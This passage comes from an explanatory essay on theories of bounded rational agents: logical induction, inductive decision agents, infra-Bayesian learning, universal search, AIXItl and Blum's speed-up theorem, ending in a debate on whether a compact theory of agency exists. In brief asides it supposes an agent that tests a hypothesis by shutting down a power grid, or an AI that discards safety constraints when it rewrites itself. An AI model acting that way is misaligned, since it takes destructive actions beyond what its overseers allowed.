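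It isn't obvious that such prices exist, because the traders' orders depend on the prices and the prices have to take account of the orders. Consider the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". A trader that bought below 50 cents, when the statement is true, and sold at any other price, when it is false, would always profit. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude such traders by requiring orders to change continuously with prices. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between.

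The logical induction algorithm combines the traders into one big trader, adding more each day and giving each a limited budget and a small weight. On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the big trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever the truth turns out to be. The big trader's total gains can therefore never exceed ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the big trader could too, so no single trader can.

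### What a logical inductor learns

In the limit of infinite time, a logical inductor's probabilities obey all the laws of probability theory. The inductor also learns many patterns long before it could check them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this. For large enough n, a logical inductor expects by day n that the program will give one of those outputs for input n, even if running it on that input would take far longer. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough earlier ones.

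A logical inductor comes to trust its own axioms in a similar way. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor is almost certain by day n that no proof of f(n) symbols or fewer derives a contradiction from the axioms. But it never becomes certain that the axioms are consistent. It therefore gains confidence in its own reasoning without the kind of proof that causes the Löbian obstacle.

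It also trusts its future beliefs. Roughly speaking,

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

The inductor's probability for a statement, conditional on its later assigning that statement a probability above 95%, is already at least about 95%. Its current probabilities also match its expected future probabilities. For the digit of π, it assigns a 10% chance to becoming certain that the digit is a 7 and a 90% chance to becoming certain that it isn't, which averages to 10%.

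The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "above p" with one that takes effect gradually, because an agent shouldn't always trust its later self. Let φ be the statement "tomorrow I will give this statement a probability below 50%". If the agent learns today that tomorrow's probability will be exactly 50%, then φ is false and it should disagree with its later self, as a logical inductor does. If a logical inductor learns only that tomorrow's probability will be extremely close to 50%, it gives φ a probability of about 50%.

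Self-trust is the guarantee most relevant to safety, because an agent that trusts its later beliefs has less reason to prevent itself from changing its mind. But the theorem covers only the beliefs of a single reasoner that keeps running the same algorithm. An agent deciding whether to build a different system would also need to know what that system will do.

### No deadline for good beliefs

The time limits in this theory apply to the traders. The inductor must be computable, but it can take any amount of time each day, and it needs far more computation than the traders it must withstand. Garrabrant and colleagues admit its "abysmal runtime". They intend it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate, much like Solomonoff's uncomputable method of prediction, on which AIXI is based.

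No computable function gives a general deadline by which the inductor's beliefs become good. Suppose a computable function f(φ, ε) gave a day after which the inductor's probability for any provable φ stays above 1 − ε. A program could then decide whether any statement φ has a proof by running two searches in parallel. The first looks for a proof of φ. The second looks for an ε and a day after f(φ, ε) on which the probability of φ is 1 − ε or less, which would show that φ has no proof. One of the searches must succeed, because the inductor's probability for an unprovable statement doesn't approach 1. But no program can decide for every statement whether it has a proof, so no such f exists.

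The Open Philanthropy reviewer's complaint about "Inductive Coherence" also applies to logical induction. A logical inductor's prices could be nonsense for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days, because no trader can make unlimited profits in a finite number of days.

Someone who cares about one conjecture also can't make the inductor concentrate on the statements relevant to that conjecture. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimates of how much computation it needs for a task. A safety researcher would want both in order to judge what a particular AI system could work out.

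### From beliefs to choices

A logical inductor has beliefs but doesn't make decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to an agent that makes decisions. In each round t, the agent sees a finite list of options, picks one, estimates its reward as αₜ and then receives an actual reward rₜ between 0 and 1. It doesn't learn the rewards the other options would have given. It tries only to get the highest reward in the current round, regardless of the effect on later rounds.

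The agent has to compare its own choices with those of rival hypotheses. In this theory, a hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward hₜ for taking it. The designer decides which hypotheses to include, such as all programs that run within a set time limit in round t, or all programs of up to 8 megabytes.

Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two requirements. The first is that it doesn't overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

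$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha_t-r_t)\le 0.$$

This is easy to satisfy by itself. An agent could always pick the worst option and correctly estimate that it will do badly.

The second requirement is that the agent test its rivals. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent may go on rejecting it only if it has tried the recommendations and found them disappointing. Let M be the set of rounds in which the agent tests the hypothesis by doing what it recommends. The hypothesis then has the record

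$$\sum_{t\in M,\; t\le T}(r_t-h_t),$$

and for the rejections to be justified, this sum has to fall without limit. A hypothesis that keeps its promises never gets such a record. The agent must therefore eventually estimate at least as much as that hypothesis promises, and by the first requirement it must actually earn that much on average.

Suppose that in round t the agent can either take a sure payment xₜ or bet on the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. One hypothesis always takes the sure payment and promises exactly xₜ, so its promise is always met. Others always bet and promise slightly less than ½. If the agent can't predict the digits, betting pays ½ on average in the tests, which is more than these hypotheses promised. The agent must therefore come to earn the larger of ½ and xₜ on average, which it can do only by betting when xₜ is below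 ½ and taking the payment when it is above. If the payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, this earns an average of 0.55 a round, compared with 0.5 for always betting and 0.45 for always taking the payment.

Savage's bettor can now act well without computing the digits, but only after many rounds of practice. Oesterheld and colleagues don't think anyone can do much better. They say no theory can specify the best way for an agent to use a fixed amount of computing time, such as ten hours, on every problem it might face.

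### Agents that others can predict

The theory also covers situations in which the rewards depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. Suppose option A always pays ½, while option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this situation and nothing if it chooses B. A logically omniscient agent would know its choice in advance. If it was going to choose A, B would be worth 1 and the agent should switch to B. If it was going to choose B, B would be worth nothing and it should switch to A. An agent that knows its choice therefore cannot choose the best option.

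A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take A. Each time the agent tests a hypothesis that recommends B and promises 1, it gets nothing, so the hypothesis's record keeps falling. The agent can make these tests very rare. If it runs them in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it runs only 20 in the first million rounds and loses 10 points out of a possible 500,000.

Testing also solves the problem of the $5 and $10 notes if the agent faces it repeatedly. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 note predicts the reward correctly in every test, so the agent can't keep believing that taking the note would leave it with nothing.

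Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when several of these agents play a game against one another, they can settle on any individually rational outcome, meaning one in which each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, a player can guarantee itself 1 point by defecting, so the agents can settle on mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2 points, or on mutual defection.

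Two identical agents that care only about the current round can keep cooperating if they always test defection in the same rounds. Each then earns 1 point from defecting, never the 3 points it would get against a cooperator, so defection looks worse than cooperation. If they tested it at different times, each would find that defecting earns 3 points. The rationality requirement alone is therefore not enough to predict whether two AI systems will cooperate, because the answer may depend on when each system experiments.

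This theory limits the time each hypothesis may take. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent with limited computation can meet both requirements, but the requirements set no deadline for learning anything. The theory also doesn't show that any AI system is safe. Following the second requirement would be dangerous for a powerful system, because it may have to keep testing a hypothesis that predicts a great reward for shutting down a power grid. An agent could also ruin all its future options and still meet both requirements, as long as it chose well among whatever was left.

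### Hypotheses that leave things out

Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents that are smaller than the world they live in. A Bayesian agent in this position has no true description of the world among its hypotheses, and it can swing between confident mistakes, as in the earlier example of the fair coin.

Even in a simple game, it can be hard to ensure that an agent's hypotheses include the true one. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in H may not be in H itself. If Alice uses a strategy outside H, Bob's assumption about her is false. Finding a natural class that avoids this is called the grain of truth problem, and it remains open despite some progress with reflective oracles.

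The usual remedy is to assume nothing about the world and try to do nearly as well as the best strategy in a given class. But in the problems Kosoy and Pathak study, the shortfall from that best strategy can grow with the square root of the number of strategies. An agent with two actions and a hundred possible observations has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, strategies, so the shortfall would include a factor of about 10¹⁵.

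Kosoy and Appel instead let each hypothesis describe only part of the world. For every option x, a hypothesis h gives a credal set h(x), a closed and convex set of probability distributions over what might happen. A convex set includes every mixture of its members. The outcome may follow any distribution in the set, and that distribution may change from round to round. For example, a hypothesis might be that a coin lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time. This is true of a fair coin, so an agent that considers it no longer has only two false hypotheses.

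The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the members of a credal set. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, call this Knightian uncertainty, which means uncertainty that gives no grounds for choosing a probability. The agent judges each option by the worst distribution in its set and picks the option with the best worst case. If r is the reward and y the outcome, the best worst case under h is

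$$V_h=\max_x\;\min_{\mu\in h(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

The agent starts with many such hypotheses and has to learn from experience which one is true. Its regret after T rounds is the difference between what someone who knew the true hypothesis h\* could have guaranteed and what the agent earned on average:

$$R_T = T\,V_{h^*}-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x_t,y_t)\Big].$$

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks to zero. This is easier to achieve than it sounds, because regret is measured against the best guarantee rather than the best option. Suppose the true hypothesis is that option A gives between 0.4 and 0.9 points per round on average and option B gives 0.5. Option B has the better worst case, so an agent that always picks it has no regret. If A gives 0.9 every time, that agent gets 5,000 points over 10,000 rounds when it could have had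 9,000.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

An agent that plans for the worst case can change its mind for bad reasons when it learns something. Suppose a bag holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If the ball is yellow, the agent wins $1. Otherwise, the agent bets on red or black and wins $1 if the bet is correct.

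| Plan if the ball isn't yellow | Worst case before the draw | After hearing "not yellow", with ordinary updating | After hearing "not yellow", with infra-Bayesian updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Bet on black | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Before the draw, betting on black is better because the agent wins on all 60 black and yellow balls, whatever their proportions. If it bets on red, it may win on as few as 30. Suppose the agent then hears that the ball isn't yellow and simply updates each possible distribution. There may be no black balls, so the worst-case chance of winning is now 0 for black, while for red it is still 1/3. The agent therefore switches to red and abandons the better plan.

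The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this by remembering what the agent would have won in the cases it has now ruled out. It gives each distribution μ a weight λ and an offset b, so that a plan with payoff f has the value λE[f] + b. Let L be 1 for outcomes that fit the observation and 0 for the others. Aryal and colleagues write the update as

$$(\lambda\mu,\; b)\;\mapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b+\lambda\,\mu((1-L)f)\big).$$

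If there are k black balls, the offset becomes (60 − k)/90, which is the chance of winning on yellow. Black is then worth k/90 + (60 − k)/90 = 2/3 for every k, so the agent sticks to its plan. If it faces no Knightian uncertainty, the rule gives the same choices as ordinary Bayesian updating.

This is relevant to the safety of self-modification because an agent that updates in the ordinary way would want to rewrite itself before the draw so that it couldn't switch to red later. The infra-Bayesian agent has no such reason to do so.

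### Learning quickly with limited computation

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) gives more explicit bounds for some tasks in which each action affects the situation the agent faces next. In one type of task, a hypothesis specifies a single action for each situation. It guarantees only that the action's reward plus a score for the next situation will average at least a certain amount, and it makes no prediction about any other action. Such a hypothesis can therefore be much smaller than a full description of the world.

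Earlier work had shown that a large class of simpler problems, where every round offers the same options, allows regret proportional to √T, but it didn't bound the computation the agent would need. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a special case that an agent can learn in polynomial time. In this case, the reward depends linearly on the option and the outcome, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the option to the average outcome. For example, a hypothesis might specify how a shop's advertising affects its combined sales of tea and coffee but not how the sales divide between the two.

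A simpler warm-up method shows how the learning works. The agent keeps a record of which average outcomes it considers possible. It picks the option with the best worst case according to this record and repeats it for n rounds. If the average result doesn't fit the record, the agent enlarges the record to include it. The record starts small, so the agent is optimistic about options it hasn't tried and discovers their drawbacks by trying them.

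The agent has to enlarge its record only about log n times, so surprises add about n log n to its regret. Averaging over n rounds also leaves an error of about 1/√n in each round, or T/√n in total. Ignoring the logarithms, these two amounts are equal when n is T²ᐟ³, which makes the regret about T²ᐟ³ too. For a million rounds, the agent would repeat each choice 10,000 times and have a regret of roughly 10,000, or 0.01 per round. The main result reduces the regret to about √T, which is 1,000 for a million rounds. The true figures also include problem-dependent factors that could be large. Apart from such factors, no method can do better than √T in the worst case.

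Kosoy and Pathak's definition of an efficient learner requires the regret to be at most a polynomial in the size of the problem times T¹⁻ᵅ, for some fixed α above 0. Logical induction has no such requirement. The bound rules out a strategy that theories with guarantees only in the limit allow. An agent that needs an exponentially long calculation could put it off until so many rounds had passed that the calculation counted as quick by comparison, and its regret per round would still shrink to zero.

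Kosoy and Pathak also show that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so probably no method solves them quickly in every case. An agent in the real world would face much harder problems. Kosoy and Pathak connect their work to alignment by pointing out that AI systems have to learn about their users and one another from partial information, and they call the result a small step.

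Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes in which the situation doesn't change. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, its worst-case regret was lower than that of standard agents. This isn't very surprising, because they designed it to do well in the worst case, but it shows that a program can carry out infra-Bayesian updates and choices.

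The infra-Bayesian agent was also tested on Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either the second of two boxes or both. The first box holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents that take only the second box win $990,000 on average, and agents that take both win $11,000. The infra-Bayesian agent took only the second box. It can represent that its reward depends on what others predict it will do, which matters for AI systems that interact with people or with copies of themselves.

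### Mistakes that nobody can undo

An agent can learn by trial and error only if it can recover from its errors. In the problems that Kosoy and Pathak solve, the agent loses some reward after a bad choice but has the same options in the next round. The two doors described earlier don't allow a second try. Learning theorists use the term "trap" for a situation that an agent can't get out of.

The difficulty remains if the agent can also stay outside. Suppose it earns 0.1 per step outside a single door. It can go through at any time but can't come back. The other side pays either 1 per step or nothing, and the agent gets no evidence about which until it has gone in. If it goes in at the start with probability p, its expected regret after T steps is

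$$0.9\,(1-p)\,T \ \text{ if the other side is good},\qquad 0.1\,p\,T \ \text{ if it is bad}.$$

The larger of these is smallest when p is 0.9, where both equal 0.09T. Waiting doesn't help, because the agent learns nothing outside. However it behaves, it loses at least 0.09 per step on average in one of the two cases, so its regret can't be √T or anything else that grows more slowly than T.

Infra-Bayesianism can avoid this result by changing the standard. The agent can replace its two exact hypotheses with a single vague one, under which the other side might be good or bad. The worst case is then 0 for going in and 0.1 for staying out, so the agent stays out and has no regret. It is safe, but it will stay outside forever even if the other side is almost certainly good. If its hypotheses allow for a trap behind every unfamiliar action, it may never do anything useful.

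Designers therefore have to decide which dangers the agent should treat as possible, and the theory provides no method for this. Someone who already knows what is behind the door could solve this by telling the agent, but then the agent's safety depends on that person being right and on the agent listening. Even a perfect worst-case guarantee covers only the reward r that the designers wrote down. If r leaves out something people care about, the agent may protect its reward in every possible world and still do serious harm.

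## Is there a compact theory of bounded agents to be found?

Ngo's advice to follow the anomalies is useful only if a better theory explains them, and he conceded to Wyeth that he had assumed one does. Wyeth sees no reason to expect such a theory in advance. In *We are confused about agency*, he allows that some general principles will apply to all bounded agents, but he thinks researchers may need different theories for different aspects of agency and may never finish connecting them. Models from theoretical computer science also make him doubt that an elegant and complete theory exists.

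### The argument from the unlimited case

One commenter replied to Wyeth that a theory of agents with a resource limit b, such as b steps of computation per decision, should turn into the existing theory of unlimited agents as b grows. The agents themselves become more like an agent with no limit, so a theory that fails this test is probably wrong. Physicists use the same test. In the train example, someone on the platform finds a gap of 2Lv/(c² − v²) between the two arrivals of the light. As c grows, the gap shrinks to zero, which is Newton's answer.

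Wyeth answered that this shows what a clean theory of bounded agents would have to be like, but not that one exists. The commenter's point was that such tests also work outside physics, so elegant theories may turn up there too, but it wasn't meant as a proof. The commenter attributed the remaining disagreement to different prior expectations and left the discussion.

The test rules out some designs. The proof-searching agent with the $5 and $10 notes takes the $10 after a short search and the $5 after a long one, so it gets worse as b grows. But many designs pass. Suppose two chess programs search to a fixed depth and then count pieces, and one values a bishop at 3 pawns while the other values it at 3½. If both could search to the end of every game, they would play perfectly, because they would never need to count pieces. So knowing what perfect play is doesn't help a programmer choose between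 3 and 3½, although the choice affects how well a real program plays.

The same thing can happen in any task. Let V\*(b) be the score of the best program with limit b. A program can always leave extra steps unused, so

$$V^*(1)\le V^*(2)\le V^*(3)\le\cdots$$

If there is a maximum possible score, these values converge as b grows, but the programs that achieve them may have nothing in common from one b to the next. A compact theory would need a pattern in the programs as well as in their scores.

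### Agency and life

Wyeth compares agency with life, and so expects agents to solve common problems in similar ways through different mechanisms, as living things do. For example, an octopus and a person both focus light with a lens, but their eyes evolved separately. Deep Blue and Kasparov both looked ahead at chess, although their internal workings had almost nothing in common.

Wyeth also worries that a theory of agents tends to absorb every other theory, because agents invent theories. This problem doesn't arise in biology. If a theory of agents includes Bayesian updating, it is hard to say why it should leave out the rest of statistics. He suspects that people who want a "core" theory mean the part needed to build an agent that improves itself, and he thinks developers could probably build such an agent with very little theory.

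Benson-Tilsen accepted life as perhaps the best available comparison but drew the opposite lesson from it. In the eighteenth century, Carl Linnaeus gave biologists a scheme for classifying species. A biologist of the next generation could have said that the field was no longer confused. That biologist would have been right about the progress but would have failed to imagine an advance as large as Darwin's. Benson-Tilsen guessed that biologists in 2026 are in a similar position. For instance, they may lack a satisfying account of what makes a hand the same thing in different species.

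This is a good reply to anyone who thinks no unifying theory will come because none is in sight. But it doesn't show that such a theory would replace the study of separate mechanisms. Biologists who accepted Darwin's theory still had to study the kidney to learn how it works.

Wyeth doubted that there is a clean answer to what determines a mind's effects, any more than there is for an embryo or an ecosystem. Benson-Tilsen thought these were poor comparisons, because a mind can aim itself at something, while an embryo is fairly easy to disrupt and won't correct its course. This could make agents easier to describe than other living things. Someone who knows only that Kasparov is a strong chess player trying to win can predict that he will beat a beginner, but couldn't have predicted the result of his match against Deep Blue, which depended on what each side failed to see. Such predictions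 are least reliable where an agent's limits matter, and a theory of bounded agents has to cover those cases.

Benson-Tilsen doesn't expect a complete theory either. He compares a mind to a laptop's operating system, which has to contain a lot of detail about keyboards, screens and wifi. But its engineers wrote it in layers and relied on a few powerful ideas, so people can understand it far better than the machine code compiled from it. He hopes for a theory that compresses the important parts of a mind in this way.

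### Momentum or fitness

Ngo was once on Wyeth's side of this question. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the debate, he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for the view that intelligence is like momentum, which physicists can define exactly as mass times velocity. He himself thought intelligence was more like evolutionary fitness. Biologists need that concept but have no simple equation for it, because an organism's fitness depends on its whole body, its genes and its environment. Ngo thought realists would find it natural to believe in an ideal decision theory, and in a single correct probability for a given body of evidence even when the reasoner has limited computing power.

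Kosoy replied that fitness is just the expected number of descendants, and that mathematical models of evolution are standard. In a simple model, suppose that organisms with a certain gene leave 1% more offspring than those without it. The odds that an organism has the gene are then multiplied by 1.01 in each generation:

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ generations} = 1.01^{\,n}\times \text{odds at the start}.$$

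In a simple model of natural selection, a gene with a 1% fitness advantage that begins in one organism in a thousand will be in all but one in a thousand after about 1,400 generations. The model is compact and useful, but it takes the 1% as given. To find that number for a real gene, biologists have to study the organism and its environment.

Bayesian updating has the same form, since each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by some number. That number is easy to calculate for a hypothesis about a coin, but for one about the world economy it could take more computation than an agent has. Part of a compact theory of agents therefore already exists. Ngo and Kosoy argued about whether the rest could be equally compact.

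Kosoy also gave a positive reason to expect a clean theory. She argued that sciences become messier as their subjects become more specific. A general theory of planets, for example, should be simpler than a detailed description of the Earth. She considers rationality more fundamental than physics because it supplies the rules for forming theories, including those of physics. On this view, a human brain is messy because it is a specific case, like the Earth.

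Ngo answered that such a theory might be too abstract to use. One might learn from an abstract theory of evolution that species evolve faster when predators are present. The equivalent for intelligence might be that agents with more computing power do better in new environments, which is little help to someone designing a safe AI. Kosoy emphatically disagreed. She thought that people who wanted to build something like a bird from scratch, rather than modify an existing one, might well need an abstract theory.

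Demski didn't think his work depended on realism about rationality. He doesn't believe there is one true rationality, and he works on agent foundations because AI safety seems fairly hopeless to him while people are so confused about agency. He, Ngo and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued at length before noticing that they meant different things by "realism". Shah took denying realism to mean that a theory of rationality would be about as real as a theory of liberalism.

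In 2020 Ngo restated the disagreement as being about how much people can learn about the AI systems they worry about from the limiting case of very high intelligence. He later said he had changed his position dramatically and now held a view very close to the one he had criticised. So in 2026 Wyeth was defending roughly Ngo's 2018 position against Ngo.

Another commenter in the 2018 discussion argued that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. For example, the standard way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes on the order of n³ steps, and faster methods are more complicated. Sheffield's *the best algorithm ever* (2023) mentions one that takes on the order of n^2.371552 steps.

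Kosoy replied that mathematicians might still find a fairly simple method that gets as close as they like to the best possible exponent. If instead the methods keep getting longer as they get closer to it, there might be a short proof of that fact. In either case, people would understand how hard the problem is, even if there were no short best program. Likewise, there could be a compact theory of bounded agents without a compact best agent. Her opponent objected that some complicated things may be too hard to prove anything about.

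### Running every program at once

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a method that is close to the best possible, in one sense, for any problem whose answers are easy to check. Levin also concluded that common sense is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. He recalls that Andrey Kolmogorov ran a seminar where he challenged mathematicians over whether multiplying two n-digit numbers must take on the order of n² steps, as the method taught in schools does. Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a faster method, and Andrei Toom brought the number of steps close to n. Levin's caution about common sense applies to both Wyeth and Ngo.

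Suppose a driver wants any route through a list of cities that is shorter than 900 kilometres. It is easy to check a proposed route by adding up the distances. Levin's universal search runs every possible program at once, gives a program of ℓ bits a share 2⁻ℓ of the computing time, and checks whatever each one outputs. It stops at the first route that passes. If some program p of length ℓ(p) can find a route in time t, including the time to check it, then the search takes at most

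$$2^{\ell(p)}\,t.$$

The factor 2^ℓ(p) depends on the program's length but not on the number of cities. For long enough lists, no program can beat the search by more than a constant factor. The table shows how large that factor is, assuming the best program takes one microsecond.

| Length of the best program | Slowdown | Time the search may take |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | About a million | 1 second |
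| 50 bits | About 10¹⁵ | 36 years |
| 100 bits | About 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |
| 500 bits | About 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ | 10¹³⁷ years |

In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Jürgen Schmidhuber remarks that constants above 2⁵⁰⁰ make no sense in this universe. Five hundred bits is only about 63 characters, or one line of code. He illustrates why constant factors matter with an Olympic 100-metre race, where the last runner may be only a constant factor slower than the winner.

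Programmers can reduce the slowdown factor by using what they know about a problem. Schaul and Schmidhuber's *Towards Practical Universal Search* gives short codes to programs made from a few powerful instructions suited to the task. With 16 such instructions, each takes 4 bits, so a five-instruction program is only 20 bits long and the slowdown is about a million.

Universal search shows that a method can be short, completely general and close to optimal in the long run, which gives some support to people who hope for a compact theory. But the search contains no ideas about any particular problem, and it becomes practical only when somebody adds specific knowledge, as Wyeth would expect. Even a realist might not count it as a compact theory. In 2018 Ngo excluded brute-force methods like AIXI from what he meant by a simple and powerful theory of intelligence, for the same reason that he wouldn't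 call physics a simple and powerful description of biology.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Universal search can't easily find the shortest route, because there is no known quick way to check that a route is the shortest. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gets round this by searching for proofs. His algorithm starts with a correct program that may be very slow, such as one that tries every route. It then divides its time between three jobs:

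- It spends 10% writing out all possible proofs, looking for one that shows that another program always gives the same answers within a stated time.
- It spends 10% calculating those time limits for the problem at hand.
- It spends 80% running whichever program has the lowest time limit so far. It gives each attempt twice as many steps as the last and switches when it finds a better program.

Let p be any program that has such a proof, and let t(x) be its proven time limit on input x. Hutter's algorithm takes at most

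$$5\,t(x) + d\cdot(\text{time to calculate } t(x)) + c,$$

where c and d depend on p but not on x. The time limit is usually quick to calculate, so for large inputs the algorithm is at most about five times slower than the fastest program that anyone could prove correct. Schmidhuber reports that Hutter can bring the 5 as close to 1 as he likes.

The constant c is the time the algorithm needs to reach the right proof. For a proof of ℓ bits, c is 40 × 2^(ℓ+1) times a factor on the order of ℓ². Suppose the proof has 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, which is far shorter than a real proof of this kind. If checking it takes ℓ² steps, c is about 10³⁰⁹. A machine doing a billion steps a second would need more than 10²⁹² years to reach the proof.

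The shortest-route method that stores the best short routes takes n²2ⁿ steps for n cities. Even if its proof had only 1,000 bits, finding the proof would take more steps than using the method until there were about 1,000 cities, when the method itself would need about 10³⁰⁸ steps. The algorithm has to take the c steps only once if it remembers its place in the list of proofs, but nobody could complete them even once.

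Hutter warns that computer scientists' usual notation treats 10⁴² as just another constant. He asks whether searching for programs that are fastest in the long run will lead to ones that are fast or slow at practical sizes. His examples suggest they will be slow, though he says people may simply have failed to do better.

He also complicates the claim that better algorithms are less simple by proving that a program can be both short and fast. Adding Hutter's search routine, which has a fixed length, to the shortest program that provably solves a problem produces a program within a constant of the shortest length. For large inputs, it is about as fast as any provably correct program. The fast method is still complex, but the short program has to rediscover it while running. Wyeth expects a short algorithm for intelligence to do much the same.

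The theorem covers only exactly specified problems, and Hutter says it doesn't help with poorly specified ones. Corrigibility is currently poorly specified. Peter van Emde Boas pointed out another limitation: the proof system can't prove Hutter's algorithm correct, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. An agent that accepts only replacements it can prove correct in that system would therefore have to reject the algorithm, much as the agents in the Löbian obstacle can't approve their equals.

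### AIXItl

An agent in an unfamiliar world usually has no exact specification to work from. Hutter's AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle, is designed for this case. At each step, it runs all eligible programs of up to l bits for up to time t each. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its value, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. A program is eligible only if it comes with a proof, up to some maximum length, that its estimates are never too high.

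According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, AIXItl takes time on the order of 2ˡ × t to choose each action, where l is the maximum program length in bits and t is the time each program is allowed per action. Before it starts, it also has to search through proofs of up to m bits, which takes on the order of m² × 2ᵐ steps. If the programs have up to 100 bits and one second each, choosing a single action takes about 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, or 4 × 10²² years.

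In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter says that the best conceivable result would be an agent that takes time t per step and is at least as intelligent as every other agent that takes time t, but he warns that such an agent might not exist. AIXItl instead matches agents that take time t and have programs of at most l bits, but it takes about 2ˡ times as long as they do. A designer who has only time t learns nothing from it about how to use that time. Asymptotic bounded optimality also allows the agent a faster machine, but for l = 100 the machine would have to be about 2¹⁰⁰ times faster, which is impractical.

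Hutter designed AIXItl, a general theory of a resource-limited agent, to approach AIXI as the limits grow. It therefore meets the condition in the argument from the unlimited case, but it gives almost no guidance about agents that anyone could build, so meeting that condition is not enough to make a theory useful.

### Problems with no fastest program

The result most favourable to Wyeth is a theorem that Manuel Blum published in 1967. Blum wanted to study the resources that computations use without choosing a particular kind of machine. The blog Computational Complexity (2005) explains that he made only two assumptions about how to measure resource use. A program's resource use must be defined if and only if the program stops, and there must be a way to check whether it equals a given number. Running time and memory both qualify.

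From these assumptions, Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. Weisstein, in *Blum's Speed-Up Theorem*, gives a version in which, for every program with running time T, another program solves the same problem in time on the order of the logarithm of T. That program can be sped up in the same way, and so on forever, so no program for the problem is even close to optimal.

A commenter on *Glass box learners want to be black box* sketched how this can happen. Let f(1) = 2 and f(n + 1) = 2^f(n), so the values are 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and then a number with 19,729 digits. Suppose all programs are in a numbered list. On input N, the task is to run program 1 for f(N − 1) steps, program 2 for f(N − 2) steps and so on, and to report which have stopped.

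For N = 6, nearly all the work is in running program 1 for f(5) steps. If a programmer writes into the code the step at which program 1 stops, or that it never does, only 65,536 + 16 + 4 + 2 = 65,558 steps are left. Adding the same fact about program 2 leaves only 22. Each extra fact makes the code longer and much faster on large inputs. Blum's actual problem is also designed so that any program too fast to fit this pattern gets an answer wrong, which rules out any other shortcut.

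The programmer would have to know which programs never stop, and for some programs there is no proof either way. A correct table exists, but nobody can be sure they have it. In *asymptotes in asymptotics* (2023), Sheffield explains that this is why Blum's theorem doesn't contradict Hutter's. The faster programs exist, but Hutter's algorithm doesn't use them because they come without proofs.

In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth uses Blum's theorem to argue that there may be no best algorithm for intelligence. Researchers search for the best method by inventing better ones and by proving limits on what any method can do. Blum showed that these two efforts may never converge. Wyeth mentions Solomonoff's method of prediction as an exception, since it is the best in its class, but he thinks the class may be contrived.

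Blum's theorem shows only that some problems have no fastest algorithm, and Blum constructed his example to have this property. Sheffield asks whether matrix multiplication might be another such problem. If acting well in the world also allowed an endless series of exponential improvements, no agent would be asymptotically optimal, because no constant factor could make up for them. A given machine would still have a best program, since it can hold only finitely many. Each improvement in Blum's series needs a longer lookup table and may help only on larger inputs, so a machine with fixed memory would soon run out of improvements it could use.

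Blum's theorem is also a poor argument against general theories as such. It covers every reasonable measure of resource use and follows from two short assumptions, so it is itself a compact piece of theory about limited resources. It is the kind of result Kosoy had in mind when she suggested that people might find a short proof that the best methods get longer without limit.

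## Can safety problems be solved piecemeal, and do the theories reach real systems?

The lack of a compact theory would matter less if people could make AI safe by solving one narrow problem at a time. Benson-Tilsen doubts that they can, because an AI system that rewrites itself may discard those solutions. The most capable AI systems are also trained neural networks, and it isn't obvious that either narrow or general theories describe them.

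### What a mind keeps when it rewrites itself

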